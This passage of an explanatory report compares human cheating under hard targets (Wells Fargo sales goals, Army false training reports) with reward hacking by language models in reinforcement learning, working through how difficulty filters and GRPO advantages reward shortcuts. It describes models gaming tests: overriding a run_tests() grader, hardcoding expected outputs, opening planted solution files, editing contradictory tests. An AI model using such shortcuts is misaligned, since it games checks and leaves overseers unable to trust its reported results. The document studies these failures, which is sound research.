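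The lawyers acknowledged that this may have been partly self-serving, since pressure is a more sympathetic excuse than greed. They also hadn't chosen the records at random. And as in Atlanta, knowing that people feared dismissal isn't enough to tell whether they cheated because of the pressure or because of what they gained by it.

The directors were not neutral either. *One Take on the Report of the Independent Directors of Wells Fargo* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) calls their inquiry independent in name only. Shareholder advisers had recommended votes against all four directors who oversaw it, and it suited those directors to blame goals that executives had set.

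However, one of the bank's own investigators had reached the same conclusion long before the scandal. A 2004 memo said staff felt "they cannot make sales goals without gaming the system" and cheated for fear of losing their jobs. It projected 680 cases of gaming that year, up from 63 in 2000. It recommended that the bank consider reducing or dropping the goals, and stop threatening to dismiss people who missed them.

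The bank dropped its product sales goals for branch staff on 1 October 2016. It raised the share of pay that did not depend on performance and based bonuses on customers' experience. It also began emailing customers to confirm that they had authorised new accounts, and planned 15,000 to 20,000 branch checks a year, including visits by people posing as customers. Sales figures no longer counted towards promotions or dismissals, according to the California State Assembly Banking and Finance Committee (2017). The committee asked what would stop staff from gaming the new measure too. This was a reasonable question, because staff had already falsified phone numbers to avoid bad survey scores.

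The directors said that dropping the goals was the only definitive solution. Their misconduct figures can't confirm this, because they end in early 2016, before the goals were dropped. Even later figures couldn't have isolated the effect of dropping the goals, because the new checks would have affected them too.

### 297 days of training in a 256-day year

The Army's chief of staff commissioned a study of how much training the Army required of company commanders, who each typically lead 100 to 200 soldiers. The researchers collected every training requirement that higher headquarters had imposed, estimated how long each would take, and got a total of about 297 days a year (described in Wong 2002, *Stifled Innovation?*).

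After subtracting most weekends, holidays and other days off, they found that a company had about 256 days a year for training. The Army required about 297, so a company that used all its available days could complete only 86% of the requirements. About 254 of the required days prepared soldiers for their unit's combat mission, and 43 covered other subjects, such as preventing sexual harassment. Cancelling all the other subjects would have left a commander with two spare days a year.

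The 256 days were a generous estimate, since they included eight weekends of training and the Army's own planning figure was 242. The 297 days are less certain, because they relied partly on the judgement of former battalion commanders, and a company that met two requirements in one exercise would have needed less time. But when the Army's inspector general examined companies at 16 locations in 2012, as they went through the Army's cycle of preparing units to deploy, it also found that companies at every location had more mandatory training and administrative tasks than they could finish.

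Since headquarters had not decided which requirements mattered most, company commanders decided for themselves. They usually cut training unrelated to combat, because its absence was less noticeable. One told the researchers that commanders would hold up the tag printed with the Army's values, tell soldiers to live by it, and cancel the class. Wong wrote that superiors responded to such cuts with only "a wink".

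### How officers reported what they had not done

In *Lying to Ourselves*, Wong and Gerras (2015) studied what officers wrote in their reports when they couldn't meet every requirement and couldn't admit it. Both taught at the US Army War College and had served as Army officers. They talked with scores of officers, and some civilians, at bases across the country and at the Pentagon.

Many officers at first denied ever filing a false report. After about 20 minutes, they usually started to hint otherwise, and once they had admitted it, they gave many examples. In one unit, each squad chose its smartest soldier to take an online course nine times, once for each member, so everyone had a certificate. Another unit gave its quarterly training on sexual assault by gathering soldiers around a radio and telling them, "Don't touch girls."

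Superiors knew that many reports were false. Pentagon staff said that nobody believed the data, and one admitted submitting inaccurate figures before working there. In one brigade, companies had to report on the week's events by Wednesday, before some of those events had happened.

Some false reports could have had serious consequences. Some units in combat zones did not report contact with the enemy, because each report required a set of PowerPoint slides. One captain falsified a lieutenant's distance from an explosion so that the Army would not evacuate the lieutenant while the unit was short of leaders.

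### Words that hid the lie

Officers rarely called this lying. They called it "checking the box", "pencil-whipping" a form or giving headquarters what it wanted. Some described a false report as setting priorities or taking a prudent risk.

Wong and Gerras attribute this to ethical fading, in which people stop seeing a decision as a moral one. Euphemisms and repetition both contribute. An officer may feel uneasy the first time they sign for a meeting that never took place, but not after signing dozens of similar forms. Distance also contributes, because ticking a box feels less dishonest than lying to a commander's face. Not knowing whether anyone will use the report has a similar effect.

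Many officers who still had doubts excused their lies by saying that the requirement was stupid or that they were protecting their soldiers' time. These excuses resemble moral disengagement, which Welsh and colleagues linked to high goals in their experiments. Officers also feared standing out. If every other commander reported 100%, one who truthfully reported 85% would look like a bad leader. The Army was shrinking at the time, which increased competition for the remaining jobs.

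### What the discussions can show

The discussions are good evidence that the practice existed in many parts of the Army, since officers were admitting to something that contradicted their self-image. But they can't show what share of officers or reports were dishonest, because Wong and Gerras did not select officers at random and published no count of how many admitted to false reporting. Pressing officers for details may have drawn out the truth, but people in a group may also exaggerate to match the stories they have just heard.

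The claim about causes is weaker still. Allen, a War College colleague, sums up the study in the commentary *Army's paradox* as finding that the number of requirements drives officers to falsify reports. Testing this would take a comparison with units that had fewer requirements, which the study did not include. Inaccurate reporting is an old problem. In 1970, another War College study found it "rampant throughout the Army". Wong and Gerras returned to the subject in *Still Lying to Ourselves* (2022), seven years after their first study.

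### When some succeed and when nobody can

Some regions at Wells Fargo met their goals, so claims of success were believable and failure looked like the fault of those who missed. When regional leaders complained that the goals were too high, the division's leaders thought the complaints were a way to bargain for easier goals or hide poor management. The bank blamed and fired employees it caught cheating.

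Every Army company faced the same impossible total of required training, so everyone who read a perfect report had reason to doubt it. Superiors who had filed false training reports themselves would have seen little sense in punishing one officer for doing the same. Officers could tell themselves that the Army had left them no choice.

The Army case suggests that students given a goal of thirty words in the word puzzle might still have lied, if they expected nobody to believe their answers.

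However, most of the Army's requirements were possible individually. A commander could have held any particular class, but not all of them. Impossibility also doesn't explain why officers falsified some reports and not others. They said they reported casualties promptly and accurately because they knew why the information mattered.

A false bank account misused a customer's identity and could earn the banker a bonus, whereas a false Army training certificate often had no obvious victim. The bank's leaders were also only partly deceived. They knew that staff were selling many accounts that customers didn't need, called this "slippage", and accepted it as part of doing business.

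### The organisations that nobody investigates

The Wells Fargo inquiry began because cheating had come to light. A bank with equally hard goals and honest staff would have had no scandal and no 110-page report. If most large banks set hard sales goals, most banking scandals will involve such goals, even if the goals don't cause them. Neither the Wells Fargo case nor the Atlanta case can therefore show how often hard goals lead to fraud.

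Comparing years or regions within the bank avoids part of this problem, but the evidence still comes only from a bank where the cheating became serious. According to the 2004 memo, two other banks had dismissed far fewer people over sales incentives after changing their incentive schemes. This is useful evidence from outside Wells Fargo, although dismissals can also fall because a bank stops looking for misconduct. After the scandal, regulators had dozens of firms examine their own sales practices, according to Fox Business' *Wells Claws Back $75 Million More From Ex-Executives*. Such reviews could show how many firms had hard goals and little fraud, if the firms looked properly and published what they found.

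This problem affects the Army evidence less. The 2002 study began as an attempt to reduce training requirements, and the later discussions included officers from many units, not just those caught in a scandal. Jacob and Levitt's Chicago work is stronger in this respect because they examined classrooms across the whole school system, including the large majority that showed no sign of cheating.

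## Reinforcement learning with a difficulty filter: what a shortcut earns

Wells Fargo's leaders set goals they expected half of the bank's regions to miss. People who train AI models also choose tasks they expect the model to fail some of the time, because with common training methods the model learns from a task only when some of its attempts pass and others fail. If a shortcut passes such a task more often than honest work does, it earns more reward. The difference can be calculated, and a few training experiments show how models respond to it.

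### How trainers choose tasks by pass rate

The filter in *DAPO* replaces tasks whose attempts all scored the same during training. The practical guide *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends it over DAPO's other changes for training on mathematics, and *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) uses it in its standard method.

Other trainers limit task difficulty before training starts. In *VeriGraph* (2026), which trains models to analyse data, the starting model tries each task eight times, and the trainers keep tasks with a pass rate between 0.1 and 0.8, or one to six passes. For open-ended tasks, another model scores the answer against a list of criteria, and a high enough score counts as a pass.

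*QUBRIC* (2026) uses a narrower band of 20–50%. Its reasons are that a model learns easier tasks almost immediately and that tasks it rarely passes give noisy results. To test this choice, the researchers also trained on bands of 10–30% and 40–60%. The 20–50% band did best on two of three tests, and the 40–60% band did best on the other. The hardest band, 10–30%, did worst overall, but it also contained less than half as many tasks as the others. These tests measured the quality of the answers and did not count shortcuts.

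As a model improves, difficulty limits based on its early results go out of date. *Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning* (2026) therefore filters its remaining tasks again during training, using newer versions of the model. Success then leads to harder tasks, much as it led to higher targets in Atlanta.

Trainers can also create tasks of medium difficulty. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) starts the model partway through one of its own wrong answers, so a problem it almost always solves becomes one it often fails. Some developers train one model to write tasks for another, and reward the first model most for tasks that the second passes about half the time.

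A task that a model never passes may still be possible. In *Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026), a small model failed all 64 attempts at 147 of 2,000 competition mathematics problems. *MagicBeanStalk* (2026) took 98 problems that its model never solved and used stronger models' solutions to work out which skills the problems required. With help based on those skills, the model solved 78 of the 98 problems at least once. A filter that drops every task with a pass rate of zero therefore removes some tasks that the model could learn, along with the impossible ones.

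### What a shortcut gains over honest work

Suppose an honest attempt passes with probability p and a shortcut with probability q. If the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the shortcut's average gain over an honest attempt is q − p. In the table, q is 0.9.

| Honest success rate | Average gain from the shortcut |
| --- | --- |
| 95% | −0.05 |
| 50% | +0.40 |
| 20% | +0.70 |
| 0% (impossible task) | +0.90 |

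This shortcut earns slightly less than honest work when the model can nearly always do the task. On an impossible task, any shortcut that ever works earns more than honest work. A difficulty filter with an upper limit of 80%, like the one in *VeriGraph*, removes the tasks on which this shortcut would earn less.

Training can't reinforce a shortcut until the model tries it. Suppose a model chooses between honest work and one shortcut, and takes the shortcut in a share t of its attempts. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, the push towards the shortcut is proportional to

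t(1 − t)(q − p)

With q at 0.9 and p at 0.2, the push is about 0.007 when the model takes the shortcut once in a hundred attempts. When it takes the shortcut half the time, the push is 0.175, or 25 times as strong. A shortcut may therefore go almost unnoticed for a long time and then spread quickly. Real models have many more than two ways to attempt a task, so the formula only roughly predicts how fast this would happen.

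### How much a single pass counts

In GRPO and similar methods, an attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the spread. If a share m of the attempts pass, the average is m and the spread is √(m(1 − m)), so the advantage of each pass is

(1 − m) / √(m(1 − m)) = √((1 − m)/m)

The advantage of each failure is −√(m/(1 − m)). For a group of eight attempts, this gives:

| Passes in eight | Advantage of each pass | Advantage of each failure | Total for all passes |
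| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 2.65 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 3.46 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 4.00 |
| 6 | +0.58 | −1.73 | 3.46 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 2.65 |

In a group of eight attempts, a lone pass counts seven times as much as each pass would if seven succeeded. If that lone pass is a shortcut, training makes the shortcut much more likely and each of the seven failures a little less likely, including honest attempts that almost worked. If seven shortcuts pass and the only honest attempt fails, it gets a large negative advantage of −2.65.

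The last column shows that total reinforcement for a task is greatest when half the attempts pass. Each passing attempt has the largest effect when passes are rare, but a shortcut that works half the time has a larger total effect per group.

*Learning from Hard Prompts* shows that when fewer than half of the attempts at a task pass, dropping groups in which all attempts pass or all fail strengthens the push away from failures more than the pull towards passes. A rare pass nearly always belongs to a mixed group already, so the filter hardly changes its average weight. But most failures on a hard task belong to groups in which every attempt failed, where they have no weight. The filter replaces those groups with mixed ones, which raises the average weight of a failure. With eight attempts per group and a 10% pass rate, that weight nearly doubles.

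The paper treats this as a loss of efficiency, because the model mostly learns what to avoid. The consequence is worse on an impossible task, because every honest attempt fails and so the stronger push is away from honest work.

### How an impossible task stays in training

Some impossible tasks get into training data by accident. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives the example of a word problem about Henry, who takes nine pills a day for 14 days. Four of the daily pills cost $1.50 each and the other five cost $7 each, so he spends $41 a day and $574 in total. The correct answer is the total, but the answer key lists 41, so a model that forgets to multiply by 14 passes while one that solves the problem correctly fails.

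Suppose a model passes an impossible task in 15% of its attempts, always by a shortcut. The chance that all eight attempts in a group fail is 0.85⁸, or about 27%, so a filter that drops only groups in which all attempts pass or all fail keeps the task about 73% of the time. In about half of the groups it keeps, exactly one attempt passes and gets an advantage of 2.65. Because only shortcuts pass, every attempt that training reinforces on this task is a shortcut.

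A fair task that the model solves honestly 15% of the time would get through the filter just as often. A narrower band helps somewhat, but if trainers kept only tasks with a pass rate of 20–50% in eight attempts, the impossible task and the fair one would each be kept about 34% of the time.

As the model learns the shortcut, the chance that the filter keeps the impossible task first rises and then falls:

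| Share of attempts that pass by the shortcut | Chance that a group of eight is mixed |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 8% |
| 15% | 73% |
| 50% | 99% |
| 95% | 34% |
| 99% | 8% |
| 100% | 0% |

Once the shortcut always works, the filter drops the task, which then stops reinforcing the shortcut. By then the model has already learned it and may use it on other tasks. An upper limit on passes can remove the task sooner. If the shortcut works 90% of the time, a rule that keeps only groups with one to six passes keeps the task 19% of the time, compared with 57% for a rule that drops only unanimous groups. But trainers who measure pass rates only once, before training, will not notice that the model has come to rely on the shortcut.

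*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that DAPO's filter concentrates training on a narrow range of medium-difficulty tasks, and proposes spending more attempts on harder ones. The extra attempts should uncover more honest solutions, but also more rare shortcuts. A shortcut that works only 2% of the time has a 15% chance of working at least once in eight attempts and a 73% chance in 64.

Models that write tasks for other models could make the problem worse. If the writer gets the most reward for tasks that the solver passes half the time, it gets full reward for an impossible task with a shortcut that works half the time. Unless something else checks the tasks, training could teach the writer to produce more tasks like this.

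### What the filter itself changes

Unanimous groups provide no training signal even without a filter, so dropping them makes room for more mixed groups but doesn't change how much a shortcut earns in each one.

Suppose a batch has 100 tasks, 60 with unanimous results and 40 with mixed ones, and shortcuts account for the passes in 10 of the 40. A filter that refills the batch would produce 100 tasks with mixed results, and shortcuts would account for the passes in about 25 of them, the same proportion as before. A filter like DAPO's should therefore make a model learn both shortcuts and honest methods in fewer steps, without favouring either.

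A band with an upper limit on the pass rate is more likely to favour shortcuts, because it also removes mixed groups in which most attempts pass. Without a filter, these nearly solved tasks can dominate training. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026), a model trained on the same mathematics problems for 20 rounds. The problems it solved in at least seven of eight attempts grew from 16.0% to 64.3% of the training weight. If trainers kept removing such problems, much more of the training would go to tasks the model often fails, where a shortcut can add more reward.

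The argument that difficulty filters favour shortcuts is therefore stronger for filters that keep only tasks within a band of pass rates than for filters that drop only groups whose attempts all get the same score. In both cases, a shortcut earns extra reward because the grader gives it the same score as honest work.

### The model that copied its reference program

In a kernel-writing project from July 2025, Baronio and colleagues blamed cheating on this mechanism. Their early seven-billion-parameter model copied the reference program, and they thought the copies were probably the only attempts that scored.

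The team compared 16 attempts at each task. If one copy scored 1.3 and the other 15 attempts scored zero, the copy's advantage would be √15, or about 3.87. The advantage would be the same if the copy scored only 0.3, because the formula divides by the spread of the scores, which cancels out the size of the reward. Training can therefore strongly reinforce a copy that the grader gives only slight credit, when every other attempt fails.

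If four of the other attempts were genuine kernels that ran twice as fast as the reference, each scoring 2.3, the copy's advantage would fall to about 0.65, while each genuine kernel would get about 1.65. Training would still make the copy more likely, but it would increase the likelihood of the genuine kernels much more.

These groups are invented, and the team did not publish how often a copy was the only attempt to score. The team later found that a more capable model did not solve the whole problem. Some tasks asked for several operations to run together in one kernel, but the larger model combined only the simple ones and used PyTorch, the standard software library, for the operation most worth speeding up. The team then gave a score of zero to any answer that used PyTorch's built-in functions for these operations.

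When the team trained a model with 14 billion parameters on easy tasks alone, the reward soon stopped rising. The team concluded that each batch needed both easier and harder tasks.

### Making the loophole harder to use

In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (October 2025), Wang, Joshi and colleagues tested how the difficulty of using a loophole affects a model's behaviour. They trained a model on mathematics problems whose prompts included a hint that gave away the answer. In one version the hint stated the answer directly. In the others the model had to do one to three steps of arithmetic to get it, so a hint for 12 might read 3×3+3.

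With the direct hint, the model earned nearly full reward within a few training steps. Each extra step of arithmetic slowed learning, but every version ended with nearly full reward. Wang and colleagues took this as support for their hypothesis that a model will exploit a loophole when doing so is easier than finding the real solution.

The experiment supports the narrower claim that harder loopholes take longer to learn. Even a loophole that took three steps of simple arithmetic was probably easier than most of the problems, so the experiment didn't include one that was harder than solving the problem honestly. It also used the same problems throughout. A fuller test would give the same hint on easy and hard problems to see whether the model ignores it when it can solve the problem without it.

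The results fit the payoff formula. A complicated hint is harder to use, so fewer early attempts will succeed by using it. But as long as using the hint succeeds more often than solving the problem honestly, training still pushes the model towards the hint.

Wang and colleagues kept only hard problems because they expected difficulty to encourage their models to exploit the loopholes. They did not test this expectation by training on easy problems too.

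They also found that a model can learn to exploit a loophole that isn't present in every task. In one experiment, they added hints to about a quarter of the problems, all from mathematical olympiads, and the model learned to use the hints where they appeared. In another, the grader accepted either the right answer or any negative number. Some models wrote out ordinary-looking reasoning and then put a minus sign in front of the result.

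### Making the tasks easier

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) provides the most direct evidence about task difficulty. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on programming problems with a loophole in the grader. The prompt included a note that a function called run_tests() would check the answer. If the model's code defined a function with the same name, that function replaced the real one, so the model could pass with a test that checked nothing.

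The researchers made three training sets of 992 problems each. For the hard set, they removed every problem the model had solved in all 16 attempts. This is only half of a difficulty filter, because it keeps the problems the model always fails. The medium set was a random sample from the full collection, and the easy set contained the easiest problems.

| Training set | Initial success rate | Average reward for an honest attempt | Reward for a successful shortcut |
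| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hard | 20% | 1.10 | 3.50 |
| Medium | 38% | 1.64 | 3.50 |
| Easy | 49% | 1.97 | 3.50 |

The success rates were measured, while the rewards are calculated from the scoring rule, which gave 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for code that compiled, assuming every attempt compiled. On these figures, a successful shortcut earned 2.40 points more than an average honest attempt on the hard set and 1.53 more on the easy set.

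Wong and colleagues trained ten models on each set and counted a model as hacking if its shortcuts came to outnumber its correct answers. Without monitoring for cheating, all ten models trained on the hard set hacked, compared with six on the easy set. Hacking also began about 70 training steps later on the easy set (p < 0.001). Training the easy-set models for twice as long hardly changed the hacking rate, so the easy problems seem to have prevented some hacking, not just delayed it.

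With only ten runs per set, a gap at least as large as ten against six would occur by chance about 9% of the time if difficulty made no difference. The delay is stronger evidence. Easier problems also reduced hacking in runs where a monitor penalised suspected cheating.

These results fit the payoff explanation, because honest attempts passed more often on the easy set and gave training more honest successes to reinforce. The prompts contained no threats about failure, but this doesn't completely rule out the psychological explanation, since a model might have learned from human writing to cheat on problems that look hard. Either explanation could account for Roth and colleagues' finding that finished models also cheat more in harder games.

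Easier tasks may not always help. When Wong and colleagues trained a model to write short biographies, it learned to invent facts because the grader rewarded detail. In one version, switching to people the model could describe more accurately made the safeguards against invention slightly less effective.

### When hard problems teach the wrong thing

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* also compares easy and hard tasks, but measures later accuracy instead of counting shortcuts. The researchers trained mathematics models separately on problems that the starting model solved in all, some or none of eight attempts. The problems it sometimes solved helped most. Training on these together with the easy ones worked better than training on all three groups.

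The researchers then trained the model on one problem at a time, using ten problems from each group. Training on an easy or medium-difficulty problem usually preserved or improved the model's accuracy on other problems. Some of the hardest problems also helped, but many greatly reduced accuracy, sometimes to below its level before training.

Some passes on the harmful problems did not depend on sound reasoning. In one geometry problem, the model wrote only the answer, 40, without using any of the angles in the question. The grader marked it correct, so training could reinforce the shortcut.

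This supports the idea that a rare pass can do a lot of harm. But the examples don't show how much of the damage came from shortcuts. Lucky guesses, wrong answer keys and bad arithmetic could also have contributed, and the researchers did not measure each one's effect.

### Training with and without a filter

Researchers have compared the accuracy of models trained with and without DAPO's filter. The *DAPO* team found that its model reached the same accuracy in fewer steps with the filter. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that the filter held back further improvement after accuracy peaked at around step 75. Neither result shows whether the filter made shortcuts more common.

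In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared reward hacking under GRPO and DAPO. They trained models that answer questions about images, using an extreme reward that gave 5 points for one exact refusal phrase and took away 1 point for anything else. Under GRPO, a separate AI judge classed 48–53% of outputs as hacking, depending on model size. Under DAPO, the figure was 67.2% for a two-billion-parameter model and 45.5% for an eight-billion-parameter model.

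This comparison can't isolate the filter's effect, because DAPO also changes how far each update can move the model, and Yao and colleagues think this change explains the pattern. Honest answers also earned no reward on any question, so the comparison can't show whether a filter matters more when honest work is sometimes rewarded.

Longer training may also contribute to shortcuts. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) found shortcuts in Olmo 3.1 and linked them to its extended reinforcement learning. That comparison concerns the amount of training, so it can't show the effect of a difficulty filter.

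A controlled experiment would train copies of one model on the same tasks, with and without a difficulty filter, and count the shortcuts each copy takes. It would also add impossible tasks to only some of the training sets. No experiment making either comparison was found, though one may exist.

Such an experiment would need to compare the copies both after the same number of training steps and after the same number of mixed groups. If the arithmetic is right, a filter that drops only unanimous groups should make shortcuts appear after fewer training steps but about the same number of mixed groups. A band that also drops nearly solved tasks should increase shortcuts on both measures. Adding impossible tasks should increase them even without a filter, if the model sometimes finds a shortcut that works.

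## Language models given hard or impossible tasks

The small model that Wong and colleagues trained did less reward hacking when its training problems were easier. After training, models also tend to cheat more in games that are harder to win honestly, and less when the shortcut is harder to find. Altering a model's internal activity has had a large effect on how much it cheats, while threatening it has had little.

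### Cheating in harder games

Roth and colleagues tested five models on three games: Wordle, the Tower of Hanoi and the 15-puzzle, in which the player slides numbered tiles into order. Three of the models were American (OpenAI's GPT-5-Codex, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro) and two were Chinese (Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.6 Plus). Each model could browse files containing a planted solution and a bug in the game's code. Software recorded whenever a model opened the solution or used the bug, so nobody had to judge whether the model had cheated.

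Every model played every game ten times at each of five difficulty levels. Wordle ranged from six guesses to two, the Tower of Hanoi from three disks to seven, and the 15-puzzle from 5 random shuffling moves to 50. For most models and games, the cheating rate rose steadily with difficulty.

Harder games of Wordle are shorter, so they don't give a model more time to come across the shortcut, though harder games of the Tower of Hanoi might. In one Wordle game with only two guesses, a model read the code and noticed that the program completed any short guess with letters from the secret word. The model called this "a cheat mechanism" and planned to guess a single letter.

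Some of the recorded cheating may have been innocent. The prompts stated that models had access to the files and did not forbid opening them, so a model that opened the solution out of curiosity was counted as cheating. Gemini 3.1 Pro once rejected the short-guess trick because it broke the rules of Wordle, then looked for where the game stored the secret word.

The researchers also varied how hard it was to cheat. At the easiest of six levels, the prompt included the solution file's location. At the hardest, the file was encrypted and hidden among many others. Models cheated less as the file became harder to reach. Qwen3.6 Plus and Kimi K2.5 opened it whenever the prompt gave its location, and never otherwise.

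In a wider comparison of 12 models on 21 games, GPT-5.4 cheated in 8.5% of runs on average and GPT-5-Codex in 23.3%. The two models won almost the same share of the games in which they didn't cheat (52.3% and 52.6%), so the difference in cheating probably doesn't come from the games being harder for one of them.

### When no honest solution exists

*ImpossibleBench* gives models tasks that cannot be completed honestly. On tasks from real software projects with two contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time, Claude Opus 4.1 50% and OpenAI's o3 49%. Zhong and colleagues found that more capable models generally cheated more, and GPT-4.1, an older model, rarely managed to cheat. However, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older and weaker Claude Sonnet 3.7.

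Cheating also depended on the type of task. GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the software project tasks in which the researchers had changed one expected answer, but on only 2.9% of short programming problems with the same kind of change.

Zhong and colleagues also found that models cheated more on impossible tasks when the original version had been easy than when it had been hard. The researchers suggest that this is because a model has to understand a large body of code even to cheat on a difficult task.

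The gain from a shortcut can explain both this result and the seemingly opposite one in the games. That gain is q − p, where q is the chance that the shortcut passes and p is the chance that an honest attempt does. Making Wordle harder lowers p but leaves the solution file as easy to open, so the gain rises. In an impossible programming task, p is already zero, so a harder original task can only reduce the gain, by lowering q. Burying the solution file also lowers q, as does hiding the tests from the model, which cut successful cheating on *ImpossibleBench* to almost nothing.

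The formula describes what training rewards, but a finished model receives no reward for passing. It may still behave this way because training taught it to choose whichever method is likely to work, or because it learned from human writing that people do so.

None of this tests whether models cheat more after a near miss than after falling far short. Honest code for one of these impossible tasks should fail only the altered or contradictory test, so every task is a near miss, like a round of the word puzzle that ended at eight words. A comparison would also need tasks on which honest code failed most of the tests.

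### Data with nothing to learn

Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) recorded much less cheating on a different kind of impossible task. In *BAITBENCH*, they asked seven AI agents to build programs that predict a number or a label from a table of data. An agent could see its score on a public test set, but the researchers also scored the final program on hidden data. Two AI judges then decided whether the agent had cheated.

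| Task | Shortcut | Runs judged to be cheating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Predict a number for a known source, such as a user or device | Look up the same source's earlier results | 82.5% |
| Predict a number for rows that have near-copies in the training data | Copy the result from the near-copy | 72.5% |
| Predict a label that is a random coin flip | Fit the program to the public test answers | 16.3% |
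| All three | | 57.1% |

No program can predict coin flips correctly more than half the time without cheating. If an unreachable goal were enough to make a model cheat, the third task should have produced the most cheating.

Part of the explanation is how the judges defined cheating. Agents often read the public test answers and used them to compare candidate programs, which their instructions forbade. The judges had instructions not to count this as reward hacking unless the final program exploited the answers or did much better on the public test than on hidden data. The 16.3% therefore leaves out much rule-breaking that didn't end up in the final program. The judges also disagreed most on this task, with one finding cheating in 11.7% of runs and the other in 21.0%.

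The shortcuts also differed in how dishonest they looked. Looking up a user's earlier results is a normal way to predict that user's next one, and it required only the training data. To do well on the coin flips, an agent had to use answers it had been told to leave alone, or try programs until one happened to score well. The second method works only on small tests. With 20 coin flips, a program that guesses at random has about a 6% chance of getting at least 14 right, so trying a few dozen programs will probably produce one that seems to work. With 20,000 flips, the same method would almost never produce a program that gets even 55% right.

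Finally, the agents had no pass mark. Their instructions were to get the best score they could, so an agent that scored 50% on the coin flips had not missed a target. In the word puzzle, by contrast, every student with a goal knew whether they had reached nine words.

### Larger programs and stronger models

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents tasks that were possible but often very large. The agents built 30 kinds of software, from a small program that reads data files to an entire operating system. They could see tests of individual features, while hidden tests checked whether the features worked together as the instructions required. The researchers measured the gap between the pass rates on the visible and hidden tests.

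The gap grew with the size of the task. Among the worst tenth of results, the gap rose by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the length of a working solution. Stronger models had smaller gaps, although nearly all the models did well on the visible tests.

This is compatible with the finding that more capable models generally cheated more on impossible tasks. On those tasks, greater skill can help a model find a shortcut but not an honest solution. On a large but possible task, skill also makes honest success more likely.

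However, most of the gap probably came from ordinary programming mistakes rather than cheating. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, but they found few deliberate exploits when they inspected the programs. More often, an agent had written features that worked separately but not together. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because the code for grouping records couldn't use columns that the code for joining tables had created.

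In one exception, an agent asked to write a compiler, which translates programs into instructions a computer can run, instead stored the expected outputs for the visible test programs in a 2,900-line table. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The software managing the run kept the table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

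### Threats, promises and unreachable targets

If pressure makes models cheat, threats should increase cheating. Roth and colleagues tested this with three sets of prompts. In the mildest, they told the model to win. In the next, they promised a reward for winning and threatened punishment for losing. In the harshest, they added that another model would replace it if it lost or played too slowly.

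These prompts made little difference, and Claude and Gemini cheated less under more pressure. This counts against the idea that threats affect models as they affected teachers in Atlanta. But each model played only 30 games at each level of pressure. If a model cheated in about half its games, a difference of less than roughly 25 percentage points could easily be chance.

The threatening prompts also changed things other than the stakes. They included a warning that the model would be punished for "making mistakes", which could discourage it from breaking the rules, and a request to win in as few turns as possible, which could encourage it to cheat. These effects may have cancelled each other out.

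Before designing *BAITBENCH*, Prasad and colleagues ran an experiment with targets closer to Atlanta's. They asked agents to improve the training of a small language model, told them that a funding presentation depended on strong results, and gave them performance targets they couldn't reach. The agents clearly cheated in none of the runs. However, there were only a few runs, and the agents could always make more small legitimate improvements, so they never had to choose between cheating and doing nothing.

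In another test, *CheatBench*, the user repeatedly rejects an agent's business documents as worse than a reference, and the agent can open a file containing a competitor's finished work. In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) ran the test with Google's Gemma 4. In most of the runs where the agent cheated, it did so after no more than one rejection, so cheating didn't require a long series of failures. But the instructions didn't make clear whether the agent was allowed to open the file, and its reasoning gave little sign that it regarded doing so as wrong.

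### Forbidding the shortcut

In the games, instructions against cheating had a more consistent effect than threats did. Roth and colleagues found that all five models cheated less when the prompt included an instruction to follow the rules, and even less when it included an explicit ban on hacks and unintended behaviour, although some cheating continued even with the ban.

Elsewhere the size of the effect varied enormously:

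| Task | Model | Cheating with looser instructions | Cheating with stricter instructions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short programming problems, contradictory tests | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Short programming problems, contradictory tests | o3 | over 85% | 33% |
| Software projects, contradictory tests | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Software projects, contradictory tests | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
| *BAITBENCH* | GPT-5.4 | 62% | 38% |
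| *BAITBENCH* | Claude Opus 4.6 | 79% | 73% |
| *BAITBENCH* | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51% | 59% |

In the programming exercises, both the looser and the stricter instructions told models not to modify the tests. The stricter ones also told them to stop and explain if a test contradicted the task. The fall in GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1% therefore came from being told what to do about a faulty test, not just from being forbidden to edit it. On the larger software projects, nearly the same instructions reduced cheating much less.

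In *BAITBENCH*, a rule against relying on leaked or duplicated data reduced cheating by 6.2 percentage points across all agents. GPT-5.4 accounted for most of the reduction. Cheating rose for DeepSeek V4 Pro, though that could be chance. Among pairs of runs in which the agent cheated both with and without the rule, the share in which it openly questioned its method but submitted it anyway rose from 9.7% to 26.5% when the rule was added.

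### Desperation inside a model

A prompt is an indirect way to put a model under pressure, since it may have no effect. Researchers can also measure and change a model's internal activity while it works. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) describes doing this with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers had the model write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, and recorded the pattern of internal activity that distinguished each emotion. They could then measure how strongly a pattern appeared during other work, or add it artificially, a technique called steering.

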